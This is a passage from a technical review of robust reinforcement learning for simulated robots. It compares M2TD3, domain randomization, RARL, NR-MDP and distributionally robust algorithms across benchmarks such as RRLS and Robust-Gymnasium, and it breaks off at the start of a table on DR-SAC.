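- torso mass from 0.1 to 3.0 (nominal value 3.53);
- thigh mass from 0.1 to 4.0 (nominal value 3.93).

These ranges come from *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced M2TD3. They are much wider than the error in a carefully measured robot's parameters. Hopper's lightest torso has about one thirty-fifth of the nominal mass, and Ant's heaviest front left leg has 75 times its nominal mass. Hopper's nominal torso is heavier than any in the set, so the test never includes the environment where a nominal policy was trained.

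With ten values per parameter, as Tanabe and colleagues used, the test grid for three parameters has 1,000 environments. The parameters stay fixed throughout each episode. A method trained against something other than these parameter ranges, such as pushes, is tested on a different kind of change from the one it trained on.

### How each algorithm chooses its disturbances

All five algorithms build on TD3, an ordinary algorithm that trains a policy and two critics and uses the lower of the critics' estimates to avoid overestimating returns. Nominal training and domain randomization use TD3 unchanged.

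The critic in M2TD3 (max-min TD3), written Q(s, a, ω), receives the physical parameters ω as an input, so one network can estimate how the same policy would do in different environments. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The algorithm keeps five candidates for the worst ω, which start at random places in the set.
2. Before each episode it draws an environment, at random from the whole set for the first 100,000 steps and afterwards from around the candidates, favouring those that have recently been worst.
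3. At every second step it takes a batch of stored states and computes the average of Q(s, π(s), ω) for each candidate. The candidate with the lowest average counts as the current worst case.
4. It changes the policy slightly to raise that average, and at the same time changes the worst candidate slightly to lower it.
5. It replaces a candidate with a random one if the candidate is very close to another or has rarely been the worst.

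The critic's target uses the same ω before and after each step, so the adversary has to keep one environment for the whole episode, as in the RRLS test but not in robust MPO.

RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning) alternates between training a policy against a fixed adversary and training the adversary against the fixed policy. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. In the original 2017 version, the adversary applies forces to chosen parts of the robot. RRLS includes ranges for such forces, and in Hopper the force on the foot can range from −3 to 3 in each of two directions.

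In NR-MDP (noisy action robust Markov decision process), the adversary interferes with the motor commands. It outputs an action ā of the same form as the policy's action a, and the simulator carries out a mixture of the two:

executed action = αa + (1 − α)ā

If α is 0.9, a torque of 0.5 from the policy and −1 from the adversary give the joint a torque of 0.35. The robot's physics stays nominal.

### The scores

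Zouitine and colleagues trained each algorithm for five million steps on the three-parameter sets of every task except InvertedPendulum. They used ten seeds and ran five test episodes per seed in each environment of the grid. Because returns differ greatly in size between tasks, they normalized each algorithm's score v:

normalized score = (v − v of TD3) / |v of M2TD3 − v of TD3|

Nominal TD3 therefore always scores 0 and M2TD3 always scores 1. The table gives the other three algorithms.

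| Algorithm | Score | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | worst case | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| RARL | worst case | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| NR-MDP | worst case | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.31 | −2.22 | −0.04 | −0.58 |
| Domain randomization | average | 1.65 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.68 |
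| RARL | average | 0.69 | −1.30 | −0.99 | 0.47 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | average | 0.44 | −0.58 | −0.85 | −0.83 | −1.08 | −0.58 |

The two leading methods, domain randomization and M2TD3, each did best on the score they optimize, which is average return for domain randomization and worst-case return for M2TD3. The exception was HalfCheetah, where domain randomization also had a slightly better worst case, and M2TD3's average return was about a third lower (4,001 compared with 6,170). Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is so stable under changes in mass and friction that a cautious policy gains nothing. In Ant, M2TD3's average return was about a quarter lower than domain randomization's, but its worst-case return was 2,323, compared with 20 for domain randomization.

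In the paper's table, RARL had a better worst case than domain randomization in Ant and HumanoidStandup, but the paper's discussion lists the other three tasks instead. RARL beat the nominal policy in the worst case on every task, but had a lower average in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker.

The normalization exaggerates differences in tasks where M2TD3 barely improves on TD3. In HumanoidStandup, M2TD3's worst-case return is only 11% higher than TD3's, so NR-MDP's return, which is 25% below TD3's, becomes a score of −2.22. Excluding this task changes NR-MDP's mean worst-case score from −0.58 to about −0.18.

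A robot can also score 1 and still perform poorly. M2TD3's worst-case return in Hopper was 274, whereas Tanabe and colleagues report a return of about 3,010 for TD3 in the nominal environment.

### What ten seeds can establish

The next table gives the worst-case returns behind M2TD3's lead over domain randomization, with standard deviations across seeds. The last column is the standard error of the difference, calculated from those standard deviations with ten seeds per method.

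| Task | M2TD3 | Domain randomization | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,323 ± 649 | 20 ± 395 | 2,303 | 240 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,032 ± 410 | 2,211 ± 916 | −180 | 317 |
| Hopper | 274 ± 132 | 245 ± 167 | 29 | 67 |
| HumanoidStandup | 71,901 ± 24,317 | 64,887 ± 30,049 | 7,014 | 12,224 |
| Walker | 2,214 ± 1,330 | 1,318 ± 778 | 896 | 487 |

The difference is clearly larger than chance would produce only in Ant. In Walker it is a little under two standard errors, and in the other three environments it is less than one. In HumanoidStandup, the normalized scores of M2TD3 and domain randomization differ by less than 1, while their standard deviations are 3.3 and 4.1.

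M2TD3's advantage over nominal TD3 is much better established, exceeding four standard errors in every task except HumanoidStandup. RRLS therefore provides good evidence that training on the right set of masses and frictions improves performance under the worst of them. The evidence that worst-case training helps more than domain randomization over the same set comes mainly from one four-legged robot.

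### Did RARL and NR-MDP train for a different test?

M2TD3 and domain randomization both trained on the parameter ranges used in the test, and both did better than RARL and NR-MDP. If RARL trained against forces and NR-MDP against altered actions, their worse results would be evidence that robustness to one kind of change doesn't carry over to another.

The description is right for NR-MDP, because its adversary can only alter actions. It is unclear whether it is right for RARL. Zouitine and colleagues state that RARL and NR-MDP trained on different uncertainty sets, but neither the main text nor the appendix specifies RARL's. The software's adversary module can change physical parameters as well as apply forces, so RARL could have trained against either. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper from the same month, uses a RARL adversary that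 picks the physical parameters. If RRLS used the same version, RARL trained on the same kind of change it was tested on.

Zouitine and colleagues also ran the RARL and NR-MDP policies against the adversaries those policies had trained with, which helps to separate poor training from poor transfer. The table compares those returns with the average returns on the test grid.

| Task | NR-MDP, own adversary | NR-MDP, test grid | RARL, own adversary | RARL, test grid |
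|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,580 | 4,198 | 2,900 | 4,651 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,990 | 1,389 | −74 | 207 |
| Hopper | 3,140 | 340 | 1,040 | 276 |
| HumanoidStandup | 93,700 | 92,972 | 98,400 | 104,765 |
| Walker | 5,170 | 1,501 | 3,450 | 2,493 |

In HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, NR-MDP learned the task and became robust to altered actions, but that robustness didn't help when the masses and friction changed. In HalfCheetah it scored 10,990 against an adversary that altered its motor commands, but averaged 1,389 across the grid of masses and frictions, a drop of 87%. A nominal policy also loses a great deal on this grid, but it still averaged 2,351.

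RARL's HalfCheetah policy, by contrast, earned almost no reward even against the adversary it had trained with. This alone doesn't prove that training failed, because a strong adversary can keep a good policy's reward low. But it also earned very little on the grid, with no adversary, so it probably never learned to run properly. If so, it can't show whether robustness to forces transfers to masses.

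### Why alternating training can fail

Tanabe and colleagues tested the other explanation more directly. They gave RARL the same physical parameters as M2TD3, so both methods prepared for the changes in the test. RARL still had a lower worst-case return than nominal TD3 on 16 of 19 tasks. Part of the gap comes from the underlying algorithm, because their RARL used DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. They also built a version of M2TD3 on DDPG, and it beat RARL on all 19 tasks. Those two methods had the same parameters and underlying algorithm, and differed only in how they search for a robust policy.

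They illustrate the problem with a function of two numbers:

f(x, y) = y² − x² + αxy

One player chooses x to maximize f, and the other chooses y to minimize it. The solution is x = 0 and y = 0, where neither can do better by moving alone. Suppose the players take turns and each moves to its best reply. The best x for a given y is αy/2, and the best y for a given x is −αx/2. With α = 4 and a start at y = 1, x moves to 2, y to −4, x to −8 and y to 16. The players get further from the solution in every round, as they do for any α above 2.

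If both players instead take small steps at the same time, as in M2TD3, they can reach the solution. With α = 4 and a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by √(0.8² + 0.4²), or about 0.89. The example shows how alternating training can fail to settle even on an easy problem, although neural networks are far more complicated than this function and RARL in practice stops each turn before reaching the best reply. RARL's critic also isn't told which disturbance the adversary is applying, so the environment appears to keep changing.

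RARL's low scores in RRLS are weak evidence about the effect of mismatched training, because RARL can score just as low when its training matches the test. NR-MDP is the better example of a mismatch.

### One adversary or several

A policy may also overfit to its adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) illustrates this with a robot learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north there rather than to handle strong wind in general. When the wind stops, it still leans and may fall.

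RAP (robustness via adversary populations) trains several adversaries from different random starting points and picks one at random for each episode. If the policy adapts too closely to one adversary, another can exploit the weakness. As in NR-MDP, the adversaries act through the robot's motor commands.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested RAP on Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah with changes to mass and friction that none of the adversaries could produce. Training against a single adversary did not consistently improve on PPO trained without disturbances, and new adversaries could easily exploit the resulting policies. Training against a population of adversaries improved robustness on all three tasks and did about as well as domain randomization over mass and friction.

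RAP's result suggests that training against one kind of disturbance can help with another, contrary to NR-MDP's result in RRLS. But the changes were much milder than those in RRLS. Hopper's mass and friction varied by 30% in either direction, whereas in RRLS its friction varies thirtyfold. Vinitsky and colleagues also chose RAP's training settings by testing policies on changed masses and frictions, so information about the test influenced the training, even though the adversaries did not use it.

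Keeping five candidates also helps prevent M2TD3's search from settling on one bad case. On InvertedPendulum with an unknown pole mass, Tanabe and colleagues got a worst-case return of 822 with five candidates and 577 with one, a gap of only about one and a half standard errors.

RAP did less well in a comparison on safe-control-gym, a simulation library. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) trained PPO, SAC (soft actor-critic), RARL and RAP to balance a pole on a cart. The tests applied an outside force to the pole or disturbed the cart's motor or the sensor readings. Each disturbance was random noise, a sudden lasting change, a brief jolt or a repeating wave.

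PPO, which has no robust training, most often had the highest score. RARL did best when the motor command was noisy, and RAP was often less stable than RARL or SAC. Neither RARL nor RAP did noticeably better than PPO under random forces on the pole. These forces are close to what RARL trains against, so a mismatch between training and test disturbances can't explain that result.

However, balancing a pole on a cart is a very easy task, and an ordinary controller may already be robust enough. The scoring is also unreliable because it averages over the length of the run. Glossop points out that SAC sometimes scored well because it dropped the pole quickly and had fewer steps in which to lose points. Each test used 25 runs from a single starting position.

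### Has the ranking held?

On the same three-parameter sets, Tanabe and colleagues had already ranked M2TD3 and domain randomization in the order RRLS later reported. M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return in Ant, Hopper, HumanoidStandup and Walker, and domain randomization had the higher one in HalfCheetah. The agreement counts for less because RRLS used the original M2TD3 code. Some returns also differ greatly between the two studies. M2TD3's worst-case return in Ant was 100 in the earlier study and 2,323 in RRLS, with the same parameter ranges and number of training steps. RARL's ranking changed too, from below nominal TD3 on four of the five tasks in the earlier study to above it on all five in RRLS, where RARL used TD3 instead of DDPG.

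M2TD3's advantage also depends on the width of the ranges. Tanabe and colleagues repeated two tasks with narrower friction ranges, and domain randomization then had a better worst-case return than M2TD3 in both. For Hopper, they lowered the upper limit on friction from 3.0 to 2.0. Domain randomization's worst-case return rose from 528 to 3,420 and M2TD3's from 621 to 2,880, while nominal TD3 reached 2,840 without robust training. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that when returns vary little across the range, maximizing the average nearly maximizes the minimum too, and is easier. A designer who can measure a robot reasonably well will face ranges closer to these narrower ones than to the wide ones in RRLS.

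Later methods have outperformed M2TD3 on some tasks. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) replaces the two-player game with a series of ordinary training problems. With unknown friction and torso mass in Hopper, its worst-case return was 3,358, compared with 533 for M2TD3. If the comparison is sound, M2TD3's policy was far from the best possible for that set. M2TD3 remained ahead in Ant and in the three-parameter version of HalfCheetah. The M2TD3 figures are identical to those Tanabe and colleagues published, so the two methods probably weren't run side by side, and the two very different Ant results for M2TD3 show how much scores can vary between laboratories.

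*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports better results than M2TD3 and domain randomization on most of its five MuJoCo tasks, using an agent trained in a single environment. Every method had 1.5 million training steps. This limit may have hurt M2TD3, which had five million steps in RRLS and at first learned more slowly on Walker than TD3 and domain randomization.

The newest benchmark, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), includes a clear test of RARL, which RRLS may lack. Chen and colleagues trained RARL against forces, such as pushes of up to 5 newtons on Hopper's foot, and tested it with changed gravity, body shape and motor strength. They trained domain randomization on changes of up to 10% in those same three properties and tested it on changes of up to 40%, so it faced a shift in degree.

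Chen and colleagues' benchmark uses a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy's score and 100 an expert's. On it, RARL and domain randomization together gained 6.6 points over the ordinary algorithms they build on, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 9.6. That figure doesn't separate RARL's gain from domain randomization's. Across all the robust methods in the benchmark, the lead over standard algorithms was 10.3 points under the mildest changes and 5.1 under the most severe. The benchmark did not include M2TD3 or NR-MDP, so it doesn't test the top or bottom of the RRLS ranking.

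They also found that the kind of change a method is designed for does not reliably predict where it does best. When the dynamics changed in their Hopper tests, domain randomization with SAC did best among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator. It also did best when sensor readings or motor commands arrived up to two control steps late, although its training had included no delays.

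## Robust-Gymnasium: disturbing observations, actions and dynamics separately

RRLS tests policies on changed masses and frictions, but a real robot can also have noisy sensors or motors that carry out commands inaccurately. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark that can disturb observations, actions and dynamics separately. In their tests, a nominal policy lost most of its return under a small amount of sensor noise. But they trained the robust algorithms with the disturbance already present, so those results do not measure transfer. Chen and colleagues later disturbed robust policies only during testing and found that some did better than ordinary ones, even under kinds of change left out of their training.

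### Disturbances and protocols

The benchmark has more than sixty tasks in eleven groups. They include the MuJoCo walking robots, robot arms that open doors and lift objects, a robot hand that turns a pen or an egg, and teams of cooperating agents. A user can disturb four things, although not every task supports all of them:

- the observation, meaning the sensor readings the policy receives;
- the reward the algorithm learns from;
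- the action, after the policy has chosen it and before the robot carries it out;
- the environment, meaning the robot's body or its surroundings.

The disturbance has four modes. In the random mode it is noise, and in the adversarial mode another program chooses it to do harm within fixed limits. The other two modes apply only to the environment. An internal shift changes the robot, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5. An external disturbance changes the surroundings, for example by moving a table or adding wind or a second arm that gets in the way.

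One version of the adversarial mode uses a large language model, which receives the robot's state and reward and returns a false state for the policy to act on. The false states lowered PPO's reward on Ant more than uniform noise from the same range. Attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500.

Gu and colleagues use two protocols. In the in-training protocol, the disturbance is present in both training and testing. In the post-training protocol, it is present only in testing. Only the post-training protocol measures transfer. The in-training protocol measures how well an algorithm learns in a disturbed environment, and an algorithm that learns well with noisy sensors could still produce a policy that fails when the noise changes.

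### PPO with noisy sensors, motors and rewards

Gu and colleagues' clearest transfer results are for PPO, an ordinary algorithm, on HalfCheetah. The table gives these returns as Wibowo and colleagues list them. The noise is Gaussian with mean zero, and the noise level is its standard deviation.

| Disturbance | Noise in training | Noise in testing | Return | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 5,751 | |
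| Observation | none | 0.10 | 901 | −84% |
| Observation | none | 0.15 | 616 | −89% |
| Action | none | 0.10 | 3,790 | −34% |
| Action | none | 0.15 | 3,072 | −47% |
| Reward | 0.10 | none | 6,812 | +18% |
| Reward | 0.15 | none | 6,351 | +10% |

Gu and colleagues also trained PPO with the observation and action noise, and its performance then fell less. Domain randomization helps in a similar way with masses and frictions.

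The reward experiments reversed the setup, adding noise in training and none in testing, because a trained policy no longer uses the reward. They therefore do not show how a policy copes with a new disturbance. The apparent benefit of reward noise, a gain of 10% or 18%, could easily be chance, because Gu and colleagues used only three seeds for their single-agent experiments. Noise that averages zero also does not change which policy has the highest expected return, though it might affect how the algorithm explores.

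### Why equal noise levels are not equal shifts

PPO's losses from observation noise are about twice as large as its losses from action noise. But Wibowo and colleagues caution that noise with the same standard deviation need not be an equally strong change to observations and to actions, so this doesn't mean that PPO is twice as sensitive to faulty sensors as to faulty motors.

One reason is that the disturbed quantities have different units. A HalfCheetah policy receives 17 readings, including joint angles and speeds. An error of 0.1 radians in an angle is about 6 degrees, which could matter a great deal, but an error of 0.1 radians per second is negligible for a joint turning at several radians per second. Motor commands range from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.1 in a command is a twentieth of the range.

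Sensor noise also passes through the policy before it reaches the motors, and the policy can amplify it. Suppose a motor command is a weighted sum of the 17 readings, with weights w₁ to w₁₇, and each reading has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The error in the command then has standard deviation

σ × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₇²)

If every weight is 1 and σ is 0.1, this comes to about 0.41, four times the error from adding noise of 0.1 directly to the command. With weights of 0.1, it would be about 0.04. Real policies are not weighted sums, but the harm from sensor noise still depends on how strongly the policy reacts to its readings. Two policies with the same return on clean readings can therefore have very different returns on noisy ones.

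Chen and colleagues handle the problem of units by including noise scaled to each reading's normal spread. Measurements from a real robot are a better guide to how much noise to use. For a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a computer mouse, Chen and colleagues took a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians from hardware logs, then tested values above and below these.

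### Robust algorithms trained with the disturbance

Gu and colleagues tested four algorithms designed for robustness or changing conditions, all under the in-training protocol.

OMPO (occupancy-matching policy optimization) is meant to keep learning while the dynamics change. On Ant, gravity rose and fell between normal and twice normal during training, and the wind also varied. On Hopper, the torso and foot lengths varied. OMPO performed significantly worse in both cases than when nothing changed. Some decline was likely for any algorithm, because running is harder at twice normal gravity. The experiment did not compare OMPO with an ordinary algorithm.

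The other three algorithms controlled robot arms:

- RSC (robust state-confounded soft actor-critic) estimates which parts of the state affect one another, then generates artificial experience that breaks up misleading correlations;
- ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) trains the policy against an adversary that falsifies its readings within a small limit;
- DBC (deep bisimulation for control) learns a compact description of the state that keeps only what matters for future reward.

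In the door task, the door's distance from the robot and the height of its handle changed together, as did the object's position and colour in the lifting task. RSC was more robust than ATLA or DBC and kept a stable reward throughout training, although it may have learned less efficiently because it had to generate extra experience.

The tasks suited RSC, which was designed to handle misleading correlations. ATLA addresses a different problem, small errors in the readings. Two of the benchmark's authors had also helped develop RSC. But the experiment did not fully test RSC's main purpose. A policy that learns to expect high handles on distant doors should fail when that pattern breaks, but relying on the pattern does no harm if it is the same in training and testing.

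None of these runs compares a robust policy with a nominal one under a kind of change that is new to both. They show how four algorithms learned while conditions varied, but provide little evidence about whether robust training transfers.

### Disturbing robust policies only in testing

*RobustRLlib*, the 2026 benchmark that also tested RARL and domain randomization, provides the missing comparison. Two of its authors had worked on Robust-Gymnasium, and it adds noise in the same way. Chen and colleagues trained 14 robust and 6 ordinary algorithms on the same tasks, froze the policies and tested them under 220 disturbances, with five seeds per method. They did not include OMPO or DBC.

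The results for ATLA and RSC are especially useful because both methods were tested on kinds of disturbance they hadn't trained against. ATLA trained against false readings and RSC against misleading correlations. Nearly all of the 220 test disturbances instead change the dynamics, for example through gravity, body shape or motor strength, and the rest interfere with motor commands.

On Chen and colleagues' 100-point scale, ATLA, RSC and a variant called ATLA-SA averaged 5.5 points more than the ordinary algorithms they build on, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 8.3. ATLA-SA adds a memory of the last 100 steps and a penalty for reacting strongly to small changes in the readings. Part of the gain may come from longer training, since both versions of ATLA trained for about 5 million steps and PPO for 2 million.

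Versions that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs give a fairer comparison, because the robust algorithms and IQL, the ordinary algorithm they build on, all had one million updates. ATLA scored 3.8 points higher than IQL (interval 0.8 to 6.4), and RSC scored 0.1 points lower (interval −2.7 to 2.1).

ATLA's gain is therefore some evidence that training against one kind of disturbance can help with another. A possible reason is that a change in dynamics puts the robot in slightly unexpected positions, and a policy trained to tolerate false readings may also react less sharply to these. But the comparison uses scores under disturbance, so a policy that was better at the task even without disturbance would also show a gain.

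Chen and colleagues also tested each source of disturbance separately on Hopper. Among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, ATLA-SA did best when the readings were disturbed, as expected, since it was trained on disturbed readings. It also did best when the motor commands were disturbed, which its training had not included.

A further test combined several disturbances, using ranges from a real humanoid robot system. Hopper's friction, mass and motor strength varied, its motors were noisy, its commands arrived one or two steps late, and its torso was occasionally pushed. ATLA-SA fell below half of its undisturbed score, as did RORL, the strongest of the methods trained on recorded data. The combination lowered scores more than any single disturbance did, so testing one disturbance at a time can overstate how well a policy will cope on a physical robot.

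### Changing what the policy sees

Robust-Gymnasium's sensor noise affects numerical readings, but many robots rely on cameras. RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, takes policies trained on images and tests them in altered scenes without further training. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed its results to see whether the same methods did best under every type of scene change.

The methods it tests are designed for visual learning or visual generalization, and none of them maximizes worst-case return over an uncertainty set. SVEA and SRM, for example, train on images with randomly altered appearance, which resembles domain randomization. PIE-G uses an image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, and SGQN encourages the policy to use the parts of the image that matter for the task.

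The table gives success rates in percent on Adroit, a group of tasks for a simulated robot hand.

| Method | End of training | Colour, easy | Colour, hard | Camera, easy | Camera, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 89 | 62 | 32 | 73 | 51 |
| PIE-G | 86 | 65 | 60 | 71 | 16 |
| SRM | 67 | 59 | 37 | 61 | 13 |
| SVEA | 51 | 42 | 23 | 42 | 9.9 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 22 |
| CURL | 86 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 61 | 23 |

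The methods' ranking under colour changes is a poor guide to their ranking under camera changes. PIE-G's performance falls 24% below its end-of-training level under the easy colour changes and 30% under the hard ones, but its drop under camera changes grows from 17% to 81%. SGQN does much worse than PIE-G under the hard colour changes but succeeds three times as often under the hard camera changes. CURL and VRL3 almost never succeed with new colours, yet both beat PIE-G, SRM and SVEA when the camera moves a long way.

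The robot-arm tasks show a similar limit. Training for changes in appearance did little to prepare a policy for a robot that also moved differently. With a changed background, SGQN, PIE-G, SRM and SVEA earned at least four times the return of the other three methods. When different arms replaced the one used in training, the four methods' lead was much smaller, with returns of 98 to 103 against 76 to 91 for the others.

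Wibowo and colleagues count both weather and road layout as part of the initial state, but in CARLA, a driving simulator, changes to the two had very different effects on scores. SVEA scored 90 in training, 98 in mildly changed weather and 3.3 on new road layouts. In the hard weather test, SRM lost 51% of its training score and another method, DrQ, lost 40%, but SRM still scored 45 to DrQ's 23 because it had started much higher.

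These percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read the training scores off published learning curves, averaging the last tenth of training, instead of running a clean test under matching conditions. SVEA's apparent improvement in mild weather could be an error in that estimate. Wibowo and colleagues also don't claim statistical significance. The sharpest contrasts, such as PIE-G's 60% with new colours and 16% with a moved camera, don't depend on the training scores.

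Newer benchmarks for robots that follow written instructions show similar reversals, although they do not test robust reinforcement learning. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the policy AVA-VLA succeeded slightly more often than CogACT in undisturbed tests (95% against 94%) but less often under disturbance (50% against 58%). *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) also reports that the ranking under disturbance did not consistently match the ranking without it.

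Wibowo and colleagues found that the ranking of ordinary algorithms can also depend on which component changes. They trained DQN, A2C and PPO to reach a target on a 30 by 30 grid, and changed one component of the task after 250 episodes. When the obstacles began to move, DQN's average success rate fell from 96% to 80% and PPO's from 73% to 46%. When the agent's view of the grid shifted by one cell in each direction, DQN's rate fell from 96% to 44%, while PPO's went from 73% to 76%. The algorithms kept learning after each change, so these figures combine the initial effect with any recovery. Results also varied considerably across the five runs.

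## Distributionally robust algorithms under simulated and seasonal shift

The uncertainty sets in RRLS are ranges of masses and frictions, so the designer has to know which quantities might change. Distributionally robust methods need only a nominal environment and a radius. Two recent studies compared such methods with nominal versions of the same algorithms. DR-SAC, which trains a single controller, did better in nearly every reported test, but its designers chose the radius using those tests. Robust value factorization trains a team of controllers to heat and cool a building, and two of its tests were not used to choose the radius. Its main version beat nominal training in all six comparisons on those two tests, though most of the gains were small relative to the variation between training runs.

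### Divergence balls and the dual form

For each state and action, the nominal environment gives a probability distribution p₀ over next states. A divergence ball contains every distribution p whose statistical distance from p₀ is no more than the radius. One common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p ‖ p₀) = sum over next states s′ of p(s′) × log(p(s′) / p₀(s′))

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it grows as p gives more probability to outcomes that are rare under p₀. Each state and action has its own ball, so the adversary can choose again at every step.

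A ball contains infinitely many distributions, and no algorithm can check them one by one. The dual form replaces that search with a search over a single number β:

lowest expected V in the ball = supremum over β > 0 of { −β log E[exp(−V/β)] − βδ }

V is the value of the next state, and δ is the radius. The expectation E uses only the nominal model, so an algorithm can estimate the worst case from data gathered in the nominal environment.

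Suppose a robot takes a step and lands cleanly with probability 0.9, which has a value of 10, or stumbles with probability 0.1, which has a value of 0. The nominal expected value is 9. With a radius of 0.1, the expression in braces equals 7.03 at β = 5, 7.43 at β = 8.8 and 6.74 at β = 20. The worst-case expected value is the maximum over all β, which is 7.43. Calculating it directly gives the same result, because the worst distribution in the ball raises the chance of a stumble from 10% to about 25.7%, and 10 × 0.743 is 7.43. A radius of 0.5 raises the chance to about 49%. From a radius of about 2.3, which is log(1/0.1), the ball includes the distribution in which the robot always stumbles, so the worst-case value is 0.

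For small radii, the worst case is roughly

E[V] − √(2δ × variance of V)

which gives 7.66 in the example. Training against a KL ball is therefore much like ordinary training with a penalty on actions whose outcomes vary a lot in value.

### The limit of a KL ball

If p allows an outcome that has zero probability under p₀, the KL divergence of p from p₀ is infinite. A KL ball of any finite radius therefore contains only distributions over outcomes that the nominal model already allows. Stumbles can be far more common under these distributions than in the simulator, but a broken leg cannot occur if the simulator never produces one.

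The limit is most severe for a deterministic simulator, which computes a single next state for each state and action. The nominal distribution gives that next state a probability of 1, so a KL ball of any radius around it contains no other distribution, and robust training is the same as nominal training. A pendulum 20% longer than the simulated one ends each step in a slightly different position, so its dynamics are outside every such ball.

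Noise in the nominal model helps a little. Suppose the next position follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Moving its mean by a distance d gives a divergence of d²/(2σ²), so a ball of radius δ contains shifts of up to σ√(2δ), a limit that grows with both the noise and the radius. With a σ of 1 mm and a radius of 0.5, the largest shift is 1 mm.

Total variation, another distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and it ranges from 0 to 1. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) points out that a total variation ball can contain next states that the nominal model never produces. With a radius of ρ, the adversary can move probability ρ from the best outcomes to the worst state in the whole state space. If stumbling is the worst state in the example, a radius of 0.1 raises its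 chance to 20% and lowers the worst case to 8. If the simulator is deterministic and the robot always lands cleanly, the worst case is 9, whereas a KL ball would leave it at 10.

An algorithm now needs the value of the worst state, which may never appear in its data. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) argues that no algorithm can be expected to learn efficiently in this situation without a further assumption. The usual assumption is a fail state, which earns no reward and has no exit, as when a robot has collapsed and cannot get up. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, prefer KL and the related chi-square divergence because neither needs fail states. Both avoid the assumption because their balls include only outcomes that the nominal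 model allows, which also causes the limit described above.

Assuming a fail state has a consequence that is easy to miss. If the lowest possible value is zero and the simulator is deterministic, the training target for a total variation ball is

r + γ(1 − ρ)V(s′)

This is the ordinary target with a smaller discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and ρ at 0.2, the discount factor falls to 0.79, and the policy mostly ignores rewards more than a few steps away. It might perform better on a changed robot, but a nominal policy trained with the same discount factor would do equally well.

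### How to choose a radius

*Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) chooses the size of the ball without using test results. It makes the ball large enough to contain, with high probability, the environment that produced the data, and proves this for total variation, KL, chi-square and Wasserstein sets. (Wasserstein distance accounts for how far outcomes move, so those sets can include positions close to the nominal one.) This method protects against errors in estimating the training environment, but it doesn't indicate how different the next environment will be.

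To choose a radius, a designer has to guess or try several in changed environments. If the same environments are used for the final test, picking the best radius inflates the robust algorithm's score. Among ten equally good policies whose scores differ only by chance, the best will score about 1.5 standard deviations above their average. A nominal algorithm has no radius to tune, so it gets only one attempt.

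### Robust fitted Q-iteration

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), the first practical algorithm of this kind for large problems. RFQI is designed for total variation balls and learns from a fixed dataset recorded in one environment. The dual form for total variation also has a single number to optimize for each state and action, and RFQI trains a neural network to predict that number. It then computes robust targets from the recorded steps, fits its return estimate to them, and repeats the whole process.

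Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on Cartpole with a changed pushing force and with disturbed actions, and on Hopper with changed stiffness in a leg joint. Averaged over 20 seeds, RFQI lost less reward than its nominal version, FQI, in all three tests. In Hopper, its reward hardly changed at first and then fell more slowly than FQI's or TD3's.

Panaganti and colleagues also compared RFQI with soft-robust algorithms, which need data from several environments in the uncertainty set. RFQI did better than the soft-robust algorithm on Hopper and about the same on Cartpole. This result is useful because RFQI needs data from only one environment, and a designer may have no simulator to vary. But in the main text they don't give the radius or explain how they chose it, so the tests may have influenced the choice.

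### DR-SAC

*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied a KL ball to soft actor-critic (SAC). Like RFQI, DR-SAC learns from a fixed dataset. The KL dual form takes the logarithm of an expectation, so estimating it requires several possible next states for the same state and action, but a recording of continuous movement contains only one. DR-SAC therefore generates more next states with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network trained to produce random samples resembling its training data. A second network predicts the best β for each state and action.

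Cui and colleagues used five simulated tasks, each with a dataset of one million steps. They trained a policy in the nominal environment, then recorded the data with 30% or 50% of its actions replaced by random ones. The nominal comparison was SAC trained on the same data with the same number of critics. Depending on the task, they also compared FQI, RFQI and two other nominal algorithms, DDPG and CQL. The table lists the changes and radii they tested, with some of the results.

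| Task | Changes in testing | Radii tried | Radius used | DR-SAC compared with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
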